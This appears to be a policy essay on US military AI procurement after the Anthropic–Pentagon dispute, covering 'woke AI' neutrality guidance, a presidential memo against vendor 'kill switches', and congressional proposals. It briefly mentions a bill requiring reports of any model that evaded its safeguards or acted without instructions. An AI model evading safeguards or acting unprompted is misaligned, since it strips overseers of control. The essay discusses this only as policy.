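The Pentagon's guidance is dated October 20. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that John Tenaglia, who runs the Pentagon's contracting policy, told acquisition leaders they had to comply but could adapt the wording to each purchase. He gave them three templates: a form for choosing what a supplier must disclose, language for requesting bids, and language for the contract.

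A supplier would comply mainly by producing documents. It might describe how it trained the model, disclose the model's standing instructions, and report tests that ask the same question from opposing political viewpoints. A prime contractor will usually know less about the model than the developer does, and the guidance allows for this.

It is harder to say whether refusing to help with surveillance or weapons would count as ideological. A model that declines a task has not given a false answer, so the first principle should not apply. But an official could call the refusal a judgment the developer trained into the model, and Hegseth had already attacked Anthropic's "Silicon Valley ideology". The developer could best protect itself by disclosing the refusal beforehand, since the order allows judgments that users can readily see.

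The guidance may not cover the systems at the center of the dispute. The budget office's memo exempts models on national security systems, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). If the Pentagon keeps that exemption, the guidance applies to office assistants but not to models that analysts use on classified networks.

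Critics worry that officials could use vague neutrality rules to pressure suppliers. GSA's final clause lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and stop using them at any time. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people" (quoted in Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology thought the final wording still gave officials some room to coerce a vendor, though less than the earlier drafts did.

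BSA, a software trade group, asked GSA to use widely available tests instead of undisclosed government ones. A supplier cannot easily fix a fault if it doesn't know how the government measured it. But a buyer has good reason to keep some test questions secret, because a developer could otherwise train its model to answer only those questions well. The government could publish its standards and a sample of its questions while keeping the rest secret.

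### The president's rule against "kill switches"

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, bears more directly on the Anthropic dispute. It orders national security agencies to ensure that no company is able to disable, degrade or "materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though agencies can grant waivers of up to a year.

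The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* summarizes the central demand as "no 'kill switches'". Claude Gov already appears to meet that demand, since Anthropic has no access to a model once it is on a national security system. OpenAI's arrangement is harder to reconcile with it, because the company can update its filters during use and could presumably cut off the service. The Pentagon can argue that it approved this arrangement by signing the contract, but it may not have approved each later change to a filter.

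The memorandum requires military AI to be "steerable", meaning that someone can shape its internal behavior to pursue given objectives. An agency might cite that requirement when it asks a supplier to remove trained refusals. However, the memorandum does not forbid suppliers from banning certain uses in their contracts or require anyone to build a new version of a model.

The memorandum's limits on the government are weaker. It prohibits "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", which adds little protection against surveillance that the law allows. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, accused the administration of paying "lip service" to rights and privacy law. Nobody can sue to enforce the memorandum, and a later president can withdraw it, as Trump withdrew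 the Biden memorandum it replaced.

Trump also ordered Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons within 90 days (by September 3) and then review it every year. Yearly review makes sense for a fast-moving technology, but a supplier whose contract follows "Department policy" could face a different limit each year. Senator Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI would leave Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

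### What Congress has proposed

In October, Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, put forward the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026. The bill would give the Pentagon 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). It was still a proposal as of October 8.

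Companies would have to disclose who can access their model weights and training, any sabotage or theft, and any case in which a model had evaded its safeguards or acted without instructions. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as stolen weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behavior. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

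Banks wants to give the Pentagon "the visibility it needs to stop insider threats", while Gillibrand stressed the risk of deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". The bill serves Banks' aim better, because it would require suppliers to report but would not limit which targets the military attacks or whose data it searches.

Required reporting could still have helped in the Anthropic dispute by giving officials facts about who could tamper with a future version of Claude. It might also make suppliers more candid, since a company could no longer protect itself by keeping quiet about a flaw. But companies would need some assurance that the Pentagon would not treat an honest report as evidence of hostility.

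The annual defense authorization bill is the most likely way for Congress to set firmer limits, because it passes every year and lawmakers attach many other measures to it. An earlier one created the existing duty to tell Congress about changes to Directive 3000.09. For fiscal 2027, the House version is H.R. 8800 and the Senate version is S. 4784. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) interprets both as partly an effort to check the Pentagon's power over policy, after disputes over the war with Iran and the firing of senior officers. The two chambers had not agreed on a single text when she compared the bills in mid-July.

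The Senate version would restrict some officials' travel until they met set objectives, which shows that Congress can press the Pentagon without going to court. Both versions also contain "right-to-repair" provisions, meant to help the military maintain equipment without depending on the manufacturer. That idea works better for trucks than for language models, because the military would need more than legal permission to retrain a model.

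Congress has come closer to limiting surveillance before. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to get. Such purchases were similar to Anthropic's main worry about surveillance. The Senate never voted on the bill.

### Europe has a similar gap

The European Union's broad AI law does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that a European developer that refused a military use would therefore rely on its contract.

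A 2009 EU directive on defense purchasing lets governments exclude a supplier they consider too unreliable for national security, so Constantin goes a little too far in adding that in Europe there would be "no designation to challenge". The EU's experience suggests that a general AI law does not by itself settle what armed forces may do.

### Would a statute solve the problem?

A statute would have two advantages over a supplier's ban. Elected legislators would have chosen the limit, and it would apply to any model the Pentagon used, including an open-weight model it had retrained itself. The second advantage has become more important since Anthropic's exclusion. Constantin reports that the Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that about 90% of its classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic. Anthropic's two restrictions do not cover that work, but a statute would.

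A statute would be harder to remove than a Pentagon policy, too, since Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board cannot waive it.

But government lawyers would still interpret the statute first. The precise deadline in the War Powers Resolution did not stop the boat strikes, which the administration said were not "hostilities". Government lawyers could interpret a law against "mass surveillance" just as narrowly. Congress could leave less room for argument by regulating a specific act. If agencies needed a court order to buy Americans' location data, for example, an inspector could check whether the order existed.

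Autonomous weapons are harder to regulate this way. A rule requiring a person to approve every strike would be fairly clear, but it might keep a ship from defending itself against missiles that arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. Congress would need an exception for such defenses, and lawyers could then argue about what the exception covered.

Congress could also reduce the secrecy by requiring the executive to publish at least a summary of its legal opinions on military AI by a set deadline. It passed a similar rule in 2015, after the dispute over phone records, when it required the government to review important surveillance court opinions for release. The administration would probably object that legal advice to the president is privileged, as it has in the boat-strike lawsuit. Telling only the intelligence committees would be easier but less useful, since Senator Wyden knew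 about the phone program and could not explain it to the public.

Enforcement is another weakness. Congress can forbid the Pentagon to spend money on a particular use, and officials who ignore the ban risk discipline or even prosecution. But the Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute, and its own lawyers might have approved the spending.

The biggest obstacle may be getting a law passed. A president who dislikes a limit can veto it, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A law could also outlast the reasons for it. If Congress banned fully autonomous weapons because today's models are unreliable, the ban ought to end once models improve. With an expiry date, Congress would have to vote again to keep the ban, but opponents could end it by doing nothing.

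Both sides can claim support from Congress's failure to act. The government can argue that lawmakers know about autonomous weapons and have chosen not to ban them, while a supplier can argue that lawmakers haven't caught up. In 2024 the House voted for stricter rules on buying data, but the bill did not pass the Senate and never became law.

### What could a supplier add to a law?

AI developers could help Congress write a limit that works. They know which records a model can keep and how often it makes mistakes, and they can testify about both without having power over the final decision.

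AI developers could also build systems that make the law easier to enforce. A model used for intelligence analysis might record how many people each search covered and which court order the analyst cited. An inspector general could examine those records, so the developer would not need to see the prompts. The system would have to prevent the operator from deleting the records, because otherwise the people most likely to break the law could hide the evidence.

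A contract could repeat the statutory limit and state how both sides understood it at signing. If government lawyers later adopted a looser reading, the supplier would have its own grounds to object. Congress could strengthen this by letting suppliers report suspected violations to an inspector general or a congressional committee, and by barring the Pentagon from excluding a company for doing so.

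A company could still insist on terms stricter than the law, but its case would be weaker if Congress had publicly debated the use and decided to allow it. If Congress updated surveillance law and still permitted some large-scale analysis of Americans' data, Anthropic could refuse to take part because it thought the practice was wrong, but it could no longer argue that the law had not caught up with AI.
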